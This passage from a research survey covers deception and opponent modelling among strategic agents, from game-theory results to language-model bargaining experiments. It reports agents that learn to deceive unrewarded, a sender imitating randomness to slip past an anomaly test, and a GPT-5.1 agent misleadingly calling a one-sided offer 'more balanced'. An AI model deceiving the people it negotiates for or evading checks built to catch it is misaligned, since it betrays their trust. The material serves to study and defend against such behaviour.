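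These buyers were programmed only to maximise their total reward, not to deceive. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, had deliberately rewarded deception. Their agents played soldiers who didn't know which team the others were on, and some received a bonus for actions they estimated would lower the probability that others assigned to their true team. The agents with this bonus deceived other players effectively and also played the game better. The buyer–seller study suggests that the bonus isn't needed. An agent that plans ahead, can predict its observer's inferences and has something to gain from deception will tend to discover it without a bonus.

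### Posing as a random player

A deceiver can do even better over many rounds if its victim has an explanation for bad treatment that makes resistance look pointless. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2024) models such a case with a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender divides one unit of money in steps of a tenth, and a receiver accepts or rejects its share. If the receiver rejects, both get nothing.

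The receiver thinks it faces one of three simple senders. One makes offers at random. The other two want to keep a minimum amount for themselves, at least 0.1 for one and at least 0.5 for the other. Both start by offering almost nothing, offer more after a rejection, and offer less after an acceptance. The receiver should reject low offers from these two until the offers improve, but it should accept any offer from the random sender, because rejecting one doesn't lead to better offers.

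A sender that reasons one level deeper takes advantage of this. It opens with a fairly high offer that neither self-interested sender would be likely to make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. On average, this sender kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected, with the higher figure for the sender that wanted at least half.

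Bayes' rule doesn't help the receiver, because the random sender is equally likely to produce any particular sequence of offers. The sequence 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 is as likely as 0.4, 0.7, 0.2, 0.9. The real sender is not among the three candidates on the receiver's list, and it has chosen its behaviour to exploit that.

### Checking whether the best explanation is good enough

The receiver can't include the deeper sender in its list of candidates, but it can still check whether any candidate on the list would plausibly have behaved as the sender did. Suppose the sender offers 0.4 once and then 0.1 in each of the remaining 11 rounds, for a total of 1.5. A random sender would offer an average total of 6 over 12 rounds, and would offer 1.5 or less in only about one in 180,000 games.

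Alon and colleagues built a defence out of this idea:

1. The receiver simulates what each candidate on its list would do, using 200 sample games.
2. It compresses the real sequence of offers with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, and checks whether the sequence shrinks about as much as the simulated ones. A long run of identical offers shrinks too much to look random.
3. It checks whether the total it has earned so far falls within the range of the simulated totals.
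4. It strikes off any candidate that fails either check, and never restores it.
5. When no candidate is left, it gives up on its model and rejects every further offer.

Step 5 also hurts the receiver, but it serves mainly as a threat. A sender that reasons deeply enough to deceive the receiver can also simulate it and foresee the punishment. In zero-sum games, where refusing to deal isn't an option, the agent instead chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome.

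This defence cut the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's by more than 40%. The sender still posed as random, but it varied its offers and kept the receiver's total just inside the permitted range for as long as this benefited it. With the best settings, the receiver earned about twice as much against the less demanding sender as the 0.1 per round it got when deceived. The sender that wanted at least half usually found the required offers not worth making and triggered the punishment early. The receiver then earned less than 0.1 per round, although the sender also lost heavily.

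The test limits a careful imitator more tightly over a long contest. A random sender's total typically varies by about 0.32√N over N rounds. An imitator that stays within twice that range can skim about 0.18 per round over 12 rounds, but only about 0.006 per round over 10,000. To take more, it has to leave the range. A single decisive betrayal avoids this limit, because the first unusual act may be the one that does the damage. Alon and colleagues mention that a rival might even behave generously until the end to prepare for such a betrayal, and they leave the problem open.

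They also tested their agents on the pair of three-column tables. A row player that knew the table was A opened with Bottom, as if the table were B. A column player that reasoned less deeply believed the table was B and chose Left, so it lost 4 a round. A column player one level deeper than the row player recognized the bluff and chose Right, which earned it 2 a round. Once the row player had the anomaly test, it noticed that no column player it could imagine would choose Right. It then switched to the safest row for table A, which meant playing honestly, and both sides earned 0.

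The row player gave up more than it had to. Aumann and Maschler's strategy of misleading the column player one time in four guarantees the row player at least 1 per round, averaged over the two tables, even in a 12-round game. It works against a column player of any depth because it doesn't involve predicting the column player.

### The cost of false suspicion

A test for deception will sometimes give false alarms. When Alon and colleagues' receiver met a sender that really was random, the chance of a false alarm was below one half at the loosest settings and close to 1 at the strictest. Even with loose settings, the receiver earned about 0.4 on average instead of the 0.5 it should have.

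This is partly because the range was so narrow. The setting behind the 40% improvement accepted only totals between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the simulations. A truly random sender falls outside that range 60% of the time in each round, and one failure is enough to rule it out. So the measured benefit comes from a test that few honest partners would pass. A wider range would let more of them pass but give impostors more freedom. More computing power helps somewhat, since simulating more games makes the limits more accurate, but it can't distinguish an unlucky honest sender from an impostor making the same offers.

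An agent can also be too suspicious simply because it reasons too deeply. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) added to the ultimatum game a receiver that expects the sender to be a schemer posing as a random sender. This receiver does well against a real schemer. It recognises the pretence and rejects low offers so that the sender mistakes it for a more demanding receiver and offers more.

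The more suspicious receiver does badly against simpler partners. It needs about five rounds to recognise a truly random sender, compared with two for the less suspicious receiver. It does worst against simple, self-interested senders. A schemer would start with higher offers than they do, so the receiver concludes that these senders are random and accepts most of their offers. They would have offered more after a few rejections, which would have revealed the mistake, but the receiver rarely rejects an offer and so never sees this evidence.

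In these simulations, the receiver's suspicion depended on the senders choosing precisely. When Alon and colleagues made everyone's choices much noisier, the suspicious receiver attributed random behaviour to clumsiness rather than trickery. A superintelligent rival probably makes few careless mistakes, so an agent watching it has more reason to suspect a motive behind anything odd. But if the rival was only reacting to something the agent couldn't see, that suspicion would be mistaken and could hurt the agent.

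In both ultimatum studies, each agent expects a rival exactly one level below it. The 2024 study suggests that an agent that spread its belief over several levels, as in the cognitive hierarchy model, might avoid the problem but would need more computation. Two superintelligent agents could manage the extra computation, but they still wouldn't learn from this how common schemers are, which determines how much suspicion is worthwhile.

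### Deception between equals

Alon and colleagues count a plan as deception only if it meets four conditions. The deceiver must gain from it, the victim must come to believe something false, the victim must act on that belief to its own detriment, and the deceiver must reason more deeply than the victim. By this definition, two rivals that reason equally deeply can't deceive each other. But the last condition excludes the three-column game, where about a quarter of the time the row player benefits from a false belief even though the column player understands the row player's strategy perfectly.

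That column player makes no systematic error. When it gives a table a probability of 3/4, it is right three times in four. When equals understand each other's strategies, each will sometimes believe something false, but neither can make the other wrong more often than the other expects. This limit on deception doesn't affect concealment, which is worth 1/4 per round in the two-table game however intelligent the column player is.

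Real rivals may not understand each other's strategies, which can make their errors systematic. Two agents that reason equally deeply can still differ in how they expect a naive agent to behave, or in which types of agent they consider possible. The agent with the more accurate picture of the other can exploit the difference until the other notices. Anomaly tests are useful here because they don't require a description of the deceiver. Alon and colleagues assumed that the deceiver knows how their test works. An agent could make imitation harder by keeping the test's exact limits secret or changing them at random.

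A deceiver can also give itself away in what it says. Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd (2026) report in *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* that people are generally poor at detecting lies and catch many of them only later, through confessions or new evidence. Some lies come out because the liar mentions something it couldn't have known if its story were true. A superintelligent agent can check every message for such slips before sending it, but what counts as a slip depends on what the rival already knows. A remark that looks harmless to the sender could be revealing to a rival that knows one more relevant fact.

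Two rivals would normally each have secrets. Renault treats this case separately, and the theory is less settled there. With a fixed number of rounds, the zero-sum game still has a value. If the game goes on forever, it may have no value, because the most one player can guarantee itself can be less than the lowest payoff its rival can hold it to. Knowing the rival's strategy is then an advantage, so each player has a reason to hide its strategy as well as what it knows.

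## Choosing a plan while the rival stays uncertain

An agent usually has to act before it knows whether its model of the rival is right. If the two want opposite things, it has to decide how much to risk on that model being right. If both could gain from a deal, it has to decide how much to demand and how much to reveal.

### Bait in matching pennies

Suppose a rival in matching pennies has shown heads 60% of the time over a long stretch. A matcher that now always plays heads earns 0.2 per round if the bias is real. If the bias was bait, the rival switches to tails once the matcher has committed itself, and the matcher loses 1 per round. Write x for the probability of bait. The matcher expects

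0.2(1 − x) − x = 0.2 − 1.2x,

which is positive only if x is below 1/6.

A smaller bet has the same threshold. Playing heads only 75% of the time halves both the matcher's gain against a real bias, to 0.1 per round, and its loss against bait, to 0.5 per round.

The rival also loses nothing by laying bait while the matcher is still playing 50/50. So even a very long record of 60% heads can't rule out bait, and analysing the record with more computing power doesn't help.

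The matcher can limit the damage by returning to 50/50 when heads stop appearing. Five tails in a row would be a reasonable signal, since a rival that plays heads 60% of the time has only about a 1% chance of playing tails in all of any given five rounds. By then the matcher has lost 5, which takes 25 rounds of successful exploitation to earn. A rival that knew this rule would switch to tails early.

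### Restricted Nash response

The chance of bait also depends on the matcher, because a rival has more reason to lay bait if it expects the matcher to bet. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) deals with this by changing the game so that the opponent must follow the agent's model of it with probability p, and can otherwise play however it likes. The agent doesn't find out which is happening. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes the free opponent as playing rationally and knowing what the agent believes.

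The agent's equilibrium strategy in this game is called a restricted Nash response. If p is 0, it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and if p is 1, it is a best response to the model. Johanson and colleagues give the example of a program whose designer has released a new version. An agent with a model of the old version might guess that the new one will play 75% of hands the same way, and set p to 0.75.

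In matching pennies, the restricted Nash response changes abruptly as p increases. Suppose the model predicts that the rival shows heads 60% of the time. If p is below 5/6, the free rival can show tails often enough to bring the overall frequency of heads down to 50%, so the matcher plays 50/50. If p is above 5/6, the free rival can't do this even by showing tails every time, so the matcher always plays heads. At p = 5/6, the chance that the rival is free is 1/6, the same threshold as before.

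Larger games allow compromises. Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They first built ordinary best responses to seven poker programs. For each one, they typically watched the program play five million hands, recorded how often it took each action in each kind of situation, and calculated the best reply to those frequencies in a simplified version of the game. Their model of a program was best when its opponent called and raised at random, because random play led to the widest range of situations.

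They then built restricted Nash responses to the same programs, choosing each p so that an ideal opponent could win only about 100 millibets per hand from the response. A millibet is a thousandth of a small bet, and a player that folds every hand loses 750 millibets per hand. The table shows some of the winnings, with averages over eight opponents.

| Strategy | Against PsOpti4 | Against A60 | Average |
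|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to PsOpti4 | 137 | −227 | −129 |
| Restricted Nash response to PsOpti4 | 85 | 39 | 43 |
| Best response to A60 | −442 | 2,170 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | −17 | 582 | 78 |
| Near-equilibrium program | 36 | 93 | 56 |

A60 is a weak program, but it beat every best response that the researchers had built for some other program. Even a slightly wrong model of the opponent reduced winnings. Two of the programs differed only in how long the researchers had run the calculation that produced them. The best response to one of them won 75 millibets per hand from the other, while the best response built for that second program won 106. Restricted Nash responses won 105 when built for the first program and 111 when built for the second.

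Johanson and colleagues proved that a restricted Nash response does at least as well against the model as any other strategy with the same worst-case loss. They also found that giving up a small part of the winnings against the model greatly reduced the worst-case loss. But the agent still has to choose p, and it can't learn from its records of past play how likely the rival is to change.

### Betting only what the rival has given away

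With safe exploitation, an agent doesn't need to estimate the chance that a rival's apparent mistake is bait. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes the aim as exploiting the rival's mistakes while still earning at least the value of the game on average. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015), the agent risks only what it has already gained from the rival's mistakes.

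For example, suppose the rival in matching pennies can also pass and pay the matcher 1. An equilibrium player would never pass. If the rival passes once, the matcher is 1 ahead of what it could have guaranteed itself, so it can risk playing heads for certain in one round. If the rival then shows tails, the matcher loses 1 but has still done no worse than the value of the game. The matcher can't safely risk money it won by luck, because it could just as easily have lost that money.

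In ordinary matching pennies, a matcher that plays 50/50 earns zero on average whatever the rival shows, so the rival's mistakes never give it winnings to bet with. A matcher that insists on complete safety therefore can't exploit even an obvious bias. In other games, a player can profit from the rival's mistakes while playing safely, but an equally capable rival will make few of them.

In large games, nobody can calculate an exact equilibrium, so the agent's default strategy also has weaknesses. Jeary and Turrini therefore compare exploitation with the default strategy's worst possible result. This comparison leaves the agent more room to exploit its opponent. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) start from a similar observation in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, and warn that existing methods are often vulnerable to errors in the model and to deceptive opponents.

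### Game-playing programs that adapt

The poker programs that surpassed human experts between 2015 and 2019 relied on approximate equilibrium strategies, which made them hard to beat. But such programs tend to win only slightly against weak opponents, as Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021) note in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*. Their method combines the kind of limited look-ahead those programs used with a model of the opponent, and it did better than earlier methods against the poker program SlumBot.

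More recently, Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, developed a method that checks each exploiting strategy before using it.

1. The agent counts how often its opponent takes each action in each kind of situation.
2. It looks for actions whose frequency is clearly more than 10 percentage points away from equilibrium. The statistical test limits the chance of any false alarm during a match to 5%.
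3. It builds a model with the smallest deviations that fit the evidence, and calculates restricted Nash responses to it for several values of p.
4. For each response, it calculates the most that an ideal opponent could win from it. It plays the response only if this amount is within a budget set in advance.

The last step doesn't use the opponent model, so if the model is wrong, the agent may miss some winnings, but its expected loss stays within the budget even if the rival knows its strategy. Unlike safe exploitation, this method lets the agent risk a small amount in every hand, whether or not the rival has made a mistake.

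Li and Huang tested the method on 24 scripted opponents in Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker. Half of these opponents departed only slightly from equilibrium, but in many situations. A simpler, more cautious method, which waited for proof that exploitation was profitable, never began exploiting any of those 12. Another, which immediately played a best response to its current model, lost 0.66 chips per hand to one of them. The new method eventually won 6.2 times as much as the cautious one and stayed within its budget throughout. A simple mix of an equilibrium strategy and a best response, using the same opponent model, could have lost 13.6 times the budget.

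In a larger version of Leduc, short matches often gave the agent too little evidence to confirm any weakness in its opponent, but longer matches helped. Poker players also don't see the cards their opponents fold, so an agent may have to stay in a losing hand to learn how its opponent plays. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) measures how much of this hidden behaviour an agent can observe without falling below its guaranteed result.

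More computing power would let two superintelligent rivals run the check in step 4 in much larger games, but it wouldn't give them more evidence about each other. The closer one rival plays to equilibrium, the more rounds the other needs to find a weakness and the less it gains by exploiting it.

The harm from a wrong model also depends on how the agent plans. Goodman and Lucas (2020), in *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, compared two planning methods in a simple war game. One searches a tree of possible moves, while the other makes random changes to a whole plan and keeps those that improve it. Tree search generally did better with an opponent model, even an inaccurate one, but an inaccurate model made the plan-changing method do worse. With little computing time and an unknown opponent, the plan-changing method did better without an explicit model. Goodman and Lucas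 also mention earlier results from the card game Spades, in which a wrong model sometimes helped because it made a player act against its opponent's correct expectations.

### How much to demand

Even when both agents could gain from a deal, each has a reason to hide how much it wants one. Suppose one agent has a data set that the other wants. The seller loses c by giving it up, and the buyer gains v by having it. Each value is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and each agent knows only its own value. Both name a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. Economists call this a double auction, and Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed it in 1983.

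In one equilibrium, each agent's price is a simple linear function of what it knows:

seller's price = 2c/3 + 1/4, and buyer's price = 2v/3 + 1/12.

To see why the buyer does this, take the seller's rule as given. Asking prices are then spread evenly from 1/4 to 11/12. If a buyer raises its bid b slightly, it gains a few more trades, each worth v − b to it. But it also pays half the increase in every trade it would have made anyway, and the number of those trades is proportional to b − 1/4. The two effects balance when

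v − b = (b − 1/4)/2,

which gives b = 2v/3 + 1/12. The same argument gives the seller's rule.

The bid reaches the asking price only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. If c is 0.4 and v is 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, although trading would have gained them 0.2 in total.

If the agents traded whenever v was above c, the average gain would be 1/6. In this equilibrium it is 9/64, about 84% of the maximum. Trade happens 28% of the time instead of 50%, but the missed trades are the least valuable. In another of the auction's equilibria, both agents expect a price of 0.5 and trade only when that price suits them both, which captures 75% of the possible gains.

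### Why no bargaining procedure captures everything

A better procedure can't fix this. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when the buyer's and seller's possible values overlap in this way, no procedure can produce every worthwhile trade unless someone subsidises it or forces an agent to accept an expected loss.

The reason is that an agent with a high value can always pretend to have a lower one. Suppose a procedure produces every worthwhile trade. A buyer with value v then gets the data set with probability v, the chance that the seller's cost is lower. A buyer with a slightly higher value could copy that buyer, get the data set just as often and value it slightly more. So the buyer's expected profit must rise at a rate of at least v as its value increases. Starting from zero, this adds up to at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all possible values. Likewise, the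 seller must earn at least 1/6 on average. Together they need at least 1/3, but the trades create only 1/6, so an outsider would have to pay the rest.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that, for these evenly spread values, 84% is the best any unsubsidised procedure can achieve. Greater intelligence, computing power or bandwidth wouldn't raise this limit, but the theorem assumes that neither agent can check what the other says about its own value.

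### How private information leads to war

The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states go to war, since war destroys things they could have shared. He argued that war can happen because states have private information, such as their military strength, that they have a reason to misrepresent, or because they cannot make binding promises.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) uses an example in which country 1 offers to divide a territory and country 2 accepts or goes to war. Suppose the territory is worth 1 and war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 wins 60% of the time if it is strong and 20% if it is weak, and country 1 thinks there is a 30% chance that it is strong. War is then worth 0.5 to a strong country 2 and 0.1 to a weak one.

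Country 1 could offer half of the territory, which country 2 would always accept, and keep 0.5, or it could offer only 0.1. A weak country 2 would accept the low offer, leaving country 1 with 0.9, while a strong one would fight, leaving country 1 with an average of 0.3. Country 1 expects 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72 from the low offer, so it makes that offer and goes to war 30% of the time. A strong country 2 can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak one would make the same announcement.

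Country 2 could prove its strength by letting in inspectors. But in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, country 1 knows that country 2 has a weak point at one of two sites, and the inspectors would also find out which. Suppose a surprise attack on the right site would raise country 1's payoff by 0.1 and lower country 2's by 0.3, while an attack on the wrong site would lower country 1's by 0.2. Country 1 doesn't risk an attack unless inspections reveal the right site. If they do, it attacks, and a strong country 2 ends up with 0.2 instead of the 0.5 it expects from war. A strong country 2 therefore refuses the inspectors, and the unravelling that can force out private information doesn't happen.

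### Disclosure with conditions attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, first released in 2022, is to make disclosure depend on what the other agent has committed to. Each agent submits a program that can read the other's, as in program equilibrium. The program reveals its owner's private information only if the other program is committed to the agreed deal. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes the other agent.

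In the war example, the two countries could agree that country 2 gets 0.55 of the territory if the inspectors find it strong and 0.1 if they find it weak, and that country 1 won't attack the weak point. Country 1 then averages 0.765 instead of 0.72. A strong country 2 gets 0.55 instead of 0.5, and a weak one still gets 0.1. The inspection prevents a weak country 2 from passing for a strong one to get the larger share.

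DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that programs like these can support any achievable outcome that gives each agent at least what it could secure while being punished. This includes outcomes that waste nothing, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit no longer applies. The agents can't lie because their disclosures are verified, and binding commitments prevent them from misusing what they learn about each other.

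The agents still have to choose among many possible deals, and the theorem doesn't determine which one they should pick. Country 2, for example, would prefer 0.6 to 0.55. In the simplest version, each program also has to recognise the other's exact identity. A second version extends Oesterheld's program, so it can work with programs it doesn't recognise.

DiGiovanni and Clifton present their result as an upper limit on cooperation and say that current systems lack the abilities it requires. Two superintelligent rivals might have them. With enough bandwidth, they could exchange complete programs and large amounts of supporting data. Some private information would still be hard to verify. Goals are harder to check than weapons, which an inspector can count, because even a complete record of what an agent would do doesn't determine what it wants, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed.

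### Negotiating inside secure hardware

An agent that has found a flaw in its rival's defences may offer to sell the rival a description of it. The rival will want to know what it is buying, but once it has seen the description, it has no reason to pay. This problem is called Arrow's information paradox, after the economist Kenneth Arrow.

*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the buyer and seller of a secret each send a program into a trusted execution environment, hardware designed so that not even its owner can see or change what runs inside it. The seller's program shows the secret to the buyer's, and the two negotiate a price. If both accept, the hardware releases the secret to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either refuses, the hardware deletes everything.

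Suppose the secret is worth 0.8 if the two agents cooperate, but only 0.4 to the seller alone. Without protection, the seller reveals nothing and gets 0.4. In Stephenson and colleagues' model, the programs split the extra 0.4 equally, so the seller gets 0.6 and the buyer 0.2. The programs may misjudge the price, but the buyer can limit its losses with a spending cap, and the seller's program can reject offers that are too low.

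Real hardware isn't perfectly secure, so Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several providers, so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. If p is the chance of detecting each provider's breach and C is the penalty, the secret is safe as long as its value is no more than

k(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)C / (1 − p)ᵏ.

The paper also gives a version of the underlying condition that doesn't match this formula. The formula makes sense if detecting any one breach exposes the whole group. With p at 10%, the formula gives the maximum value of a protected secret as 0.11 times the penalty if one provider can steal it, and about 3.5 times the penalty if five would have to collude.

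This protection depends on people or machines noticing a breach. If a superintelligent agent helped the five providers cut the chance of detecting each breach to 0.1%, the limit would fall to about 0.025 times the penalty, so more computing power would weaken the remedy. The rivals would need hardware that neither could break. A secret that could decide their contest might also be worth more than any penalty.

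*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes how an agent could use the same kind of hardware to commit itself to forgetting. Humans can't prove that they have forgotten something, but a program inside the hardware could inspect a secret and then verifiably lose it. The paper also lists known attacks that extract the hardware's secrets from the timing of its operations or from how it uses memory.

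Secure hardware removes the risk that the buyer will take the secret without paying, but on its own it doesn't remove the Myerson–Satterthwaite problem. The buyer's program can examine a software flaw directly, but the seller's program can't examine how much the flaw is worth to the buyer. If the buyer can instruct its program to act as if the flaw were worth less, the buyer has the same reason to understate the flaw's value as in the double auction. Both sides also learn when the programs fail to agree, which may itself be informative.

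### What language models do with more information

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested how the deals that bargaining agents reach depend on how much they know about each other. They used ten language models, usually with a copy of the same model on each side, and told each agent to maximise its own gain. The agents knew either only their own values, a little about the other side's, or everything.

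In one experiment, a buyer and a seller took turns making price offers. With a little information, they knew only whether some price would benefit both. With full information, each knew exactly what the deal was worth to the other. The researchers scored each agreement from 0 to 1 by how equally it split the gains. An equal split scored 1, and a 96–4 split would score about 0.15.

With up to six messages, full information improved the overall score, which counts a failure to agree as zero, for seven of the ten models. It raised the rate of agreement for xAI's Grok 4.7 from 80% to 100%, but the average score of those agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17. When only one offer and one reply were possible, sellers using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took 97.3% of the gains if they made the offer and 0.4% if they responded.

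In another experiment, three buyers and three sellers took part in a double auction. Here, agents with a little information knew how the buyers ranked by value and how the sellers ranked by cost. The table shows the share of the possible gains that the agents achieved.

| Model | A little information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
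| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

In all three cases, the auction still matched buyers and sellers who could have gained from trading, but the buyer's offer was often below the seller's asking price. With full information, sellers asked for higher markups over their costs in all ten models, and buyers offered less relative to their values in nine.

The agents had no private information left, so it can't explain these failures. If both agents know that the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer's value is 60, every price in between is an equilibrium. But if the seller demands 58 and the buyer offers only 42, they won't trade. The two captains approaching the narrow channel have the same problem. More intelligence doesn't obviously solve it, since each agent's best demand depends on what the other will accept.

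The results were different when agents exchanged several kinds of goods and had to find an exchange that would benefit them both. With two kinds of goods, GPT-6 Sol achieved 97.7% of the maximum total gains when agents knew only which goods the other preferred, but 90.8% when they had full information. Full information raised the total for Claude Sonnet 5 from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten kinds of goods, which gave agents many more possible exchanges to search through, full information helped nine of the ten models.

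Some agents also misled each other. One GPT-5.1 agent described a counteroffer as "more balanced" although it raised the agent's own share from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected, and they settled on a more equal deal.

These were simple games in which the researchers had assigned every value, and the reported uncertainty doesn't include how much a model's answers vary when it replays the same game. The large differences between models make it hard to predict how a more capable system would behave. In one variation, Erdogan and colleagues gave the information to a mediator, which proposed the exchange with the highest total gain for both agents to approve or reject. With full information, the results were nearly the best possible, although agents negotiating directly in the same markets did better with less information.

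## Testing whether an agent really models its rival

An agent that keeps beating its rival may have a good model of how the rival chooses, or it may have found a habit that happens to work. Suppose the rival in matching pennies repeats its move after a win and switches after a loss. A matcher that alternates between heads and tails will lose at most the first round and win all the rest. The matcher doesn't need to know what the rival expects, because the rival follows a fixed rule without expecting anything.

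*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested language models against several programs in 50-round matches of hide-and-seek, which has the same payoffs as matching pennies. In one of the game's two roles, Qwen2.5-72B won 49 of 50 rounds in each of 20 matches against a program with the repeat-or-switch habit. An agent that simply alternates would get the same score if it lost the first round. Against a 2-ToM agent, which models how its opponent learns, the model won only 37% of rounds as the seeker and 34% as the hider.

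Payoffs also don't measure how good a forecast is. If the rival will show heads with probability 55%, a matcher that forecasts 51% and one that forecasts 99% will both show heads and earn the same.

### Four measures

Researchers can learn more by scoring an agent's winnings, forecasts, belief reports and use of beliefs separately.

| Measure | What the evaluator checks | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
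| Payoff | How much the agent wins | Something went wrong, or the rival left nothing to exploit |
| Action forecasts | The probability the agent gives to the rival's next move | The agent's predictions are poor, even if it plays well |
| Belief reports | What the agent says the rival expects it to do | The agent can't state the rival's beliefs, though it may still represent them internally |
| Use of supplied beliefs | Whether the agent chooses well when told what the rival believes | The agent has trouble turning beliefs into moves |

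An agent that chooses well when told its rival's beliefs, but reports those beliefs inaccurately when it has to work them out, is weak at inference.

Each score also needs a baseline. If a rival always tosses a fair coin, an agent can make perfect forecasts by answering 50% every time, without modelling anything. Xie and colleagues therefore compared forecasts and belief reports with a constant answer of 50%.

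### Hide-and-seek against known beliefs

The k-ToM agents are useful opponents because they are programs, so a researcher can read off each one's exact predictions and its probability of choosing each move. Xie and colleagues scored each of the language model's answers by its squared distance from the true value. If the program's probability of choosing a move is 0.7 and the language model's answer is 0.6, the error is 0.01.

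OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was tested on records of finished ten-round games, so its answers couldn't affect what happened next. It wasn't told what kind of opponent it was watching or how that opponent updated its beliefs. Over 24 matches and 216 decisions, GPT-5.4's reports of the opponent's beliefs had an average error of 0.027, about twice the 0.013 it would have had by answering 50% every time.

GPT-5.4's reports were typically off by about 16 percentage points, and the constant answer by about 11. The constant did well because these opponents' beliefs seldom strayed far from 50%. Reports that rise and fall with the true belief can still be less accurate than a constant if they exaggerate the changes, so GPT-5.4's reports may have contained some information despite their larger errors.

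The records did allow better forecasts than GPT-5.4 made. A predictor trained on other games of this kind forecast the opponent's moves with an error of 0.019, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4. Unlike GPT-5.4, though, the predictor had been trained on these opponents.

GPT-5.4 did much better when it didn't have to infer anything. Given the opponent's exact rules, it forecast 52 of 54 moves to within 0.001. In another test, it chose its own move after receiving a figure for the opponent's belief. It picked the best action in 36 of 54 decisions when that figure was its own earlier estimate, and in 52 when it was the true belief. Beliefs taken from other matches led to clearly worse choices than true ones, so the content of the belief mattered.

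However, using a supplied belief doesn't take much modelling. A hider only has to know that a seeker who expects to find it on the left will look on the left. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rule like this could produce the improvement.

Training can also improve play without producing good predictions. The researchers trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good moves. Its average score per match against the 2-ToM agent rose from −13.5 to +2.3 as the seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as the hider. Another version, also trained to name the opponent's strategy and next move, improved its score in both roles too. Its forecasts had an error of 0.131, lower than before training but far higher than the constant answer's 0.052.

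These experiments were small. They used one game with two moves, and the supplied-belief test covered 54 decisions from only six matches. Nobody checked whether the better choices would have won more in live play. Some figures include retries after failed requests to GPT-5.4, and that model played its live matches with reasoning mode off but took the belief tests with it on. The researchers did not test GPT-6 Astra or any Claude or Gemini models, so the newest systems may not share this weakness.

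### Beliefs inside the network

A model that reports its rival's beliefs badly may still contain better information than it reports. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for such information in three openly available models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They used probes, which are simple formulas trained to read something specific, such as the opponent's hidden card, from the numbers inside a neural network.

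In four of five tests, the probe was more accurate than the model's own answer. A probe could in principle do the inference itself, so the researchers also trained the same kind of formula directly on the game records. This second formula came close to the original probe at estimating how often the opponent chose each move, which mostly takes counting. But it did little better than chance at identifying the opponent's type, so the network must have done some of the inference needed to identify it.

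The models used this information poorly. Acting optimally on the decoded beliefs would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games, but when Sobotka and colleagues put those beliefs into the prompt, the models didn't play consistently better. GPT-5.4 did improve when given beliefs, but it is a more capable model and its test was different. It received exactly correct beliefs rather than decoded ones that could be wrong, and it was scored on how often it chose the best action rather than on its payoffs.

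*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) measures a model's belief about its opponent after every sentence of the model's reasoning. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that always cooperated. In one example, from round 14, the model's probability of defecting rose sharply once its belief had settled on the correct opponent type. This order suggests that the belief influenced the decision, but doesn't prove it.

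A single answer can also be misleading. In *SAGE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's estimate of the probability of the same opponent move in an identical Leduc hold'em situation could range from 10% to 90%. When they gave the model a running estimate of its opponent's style, its average winnings per game rose from 0.78 to 0.93 in Leduc and from 1.44 to 2.05 in Goofspiel, a bidding game, but fell slightly in Liar's Dice.

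### People and language models

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people in two games. In one, the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The people and models always played the employee, against a program that adapted to their choices. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 people did.

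In rock-paper-scissors, players faced programs that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2, for 40 rounds each. GPT-5 beat the human average against all three. It did better against the programs that reasoned at higher levels, while people did slightly worse.

The most useful result for judging payoffs came from an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its average payoff in the inspection game rose from 14.2 to 22.4 per round when it had to predict the employer's choice before making its own. People averaged about 27. But the model's predictions were right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing.

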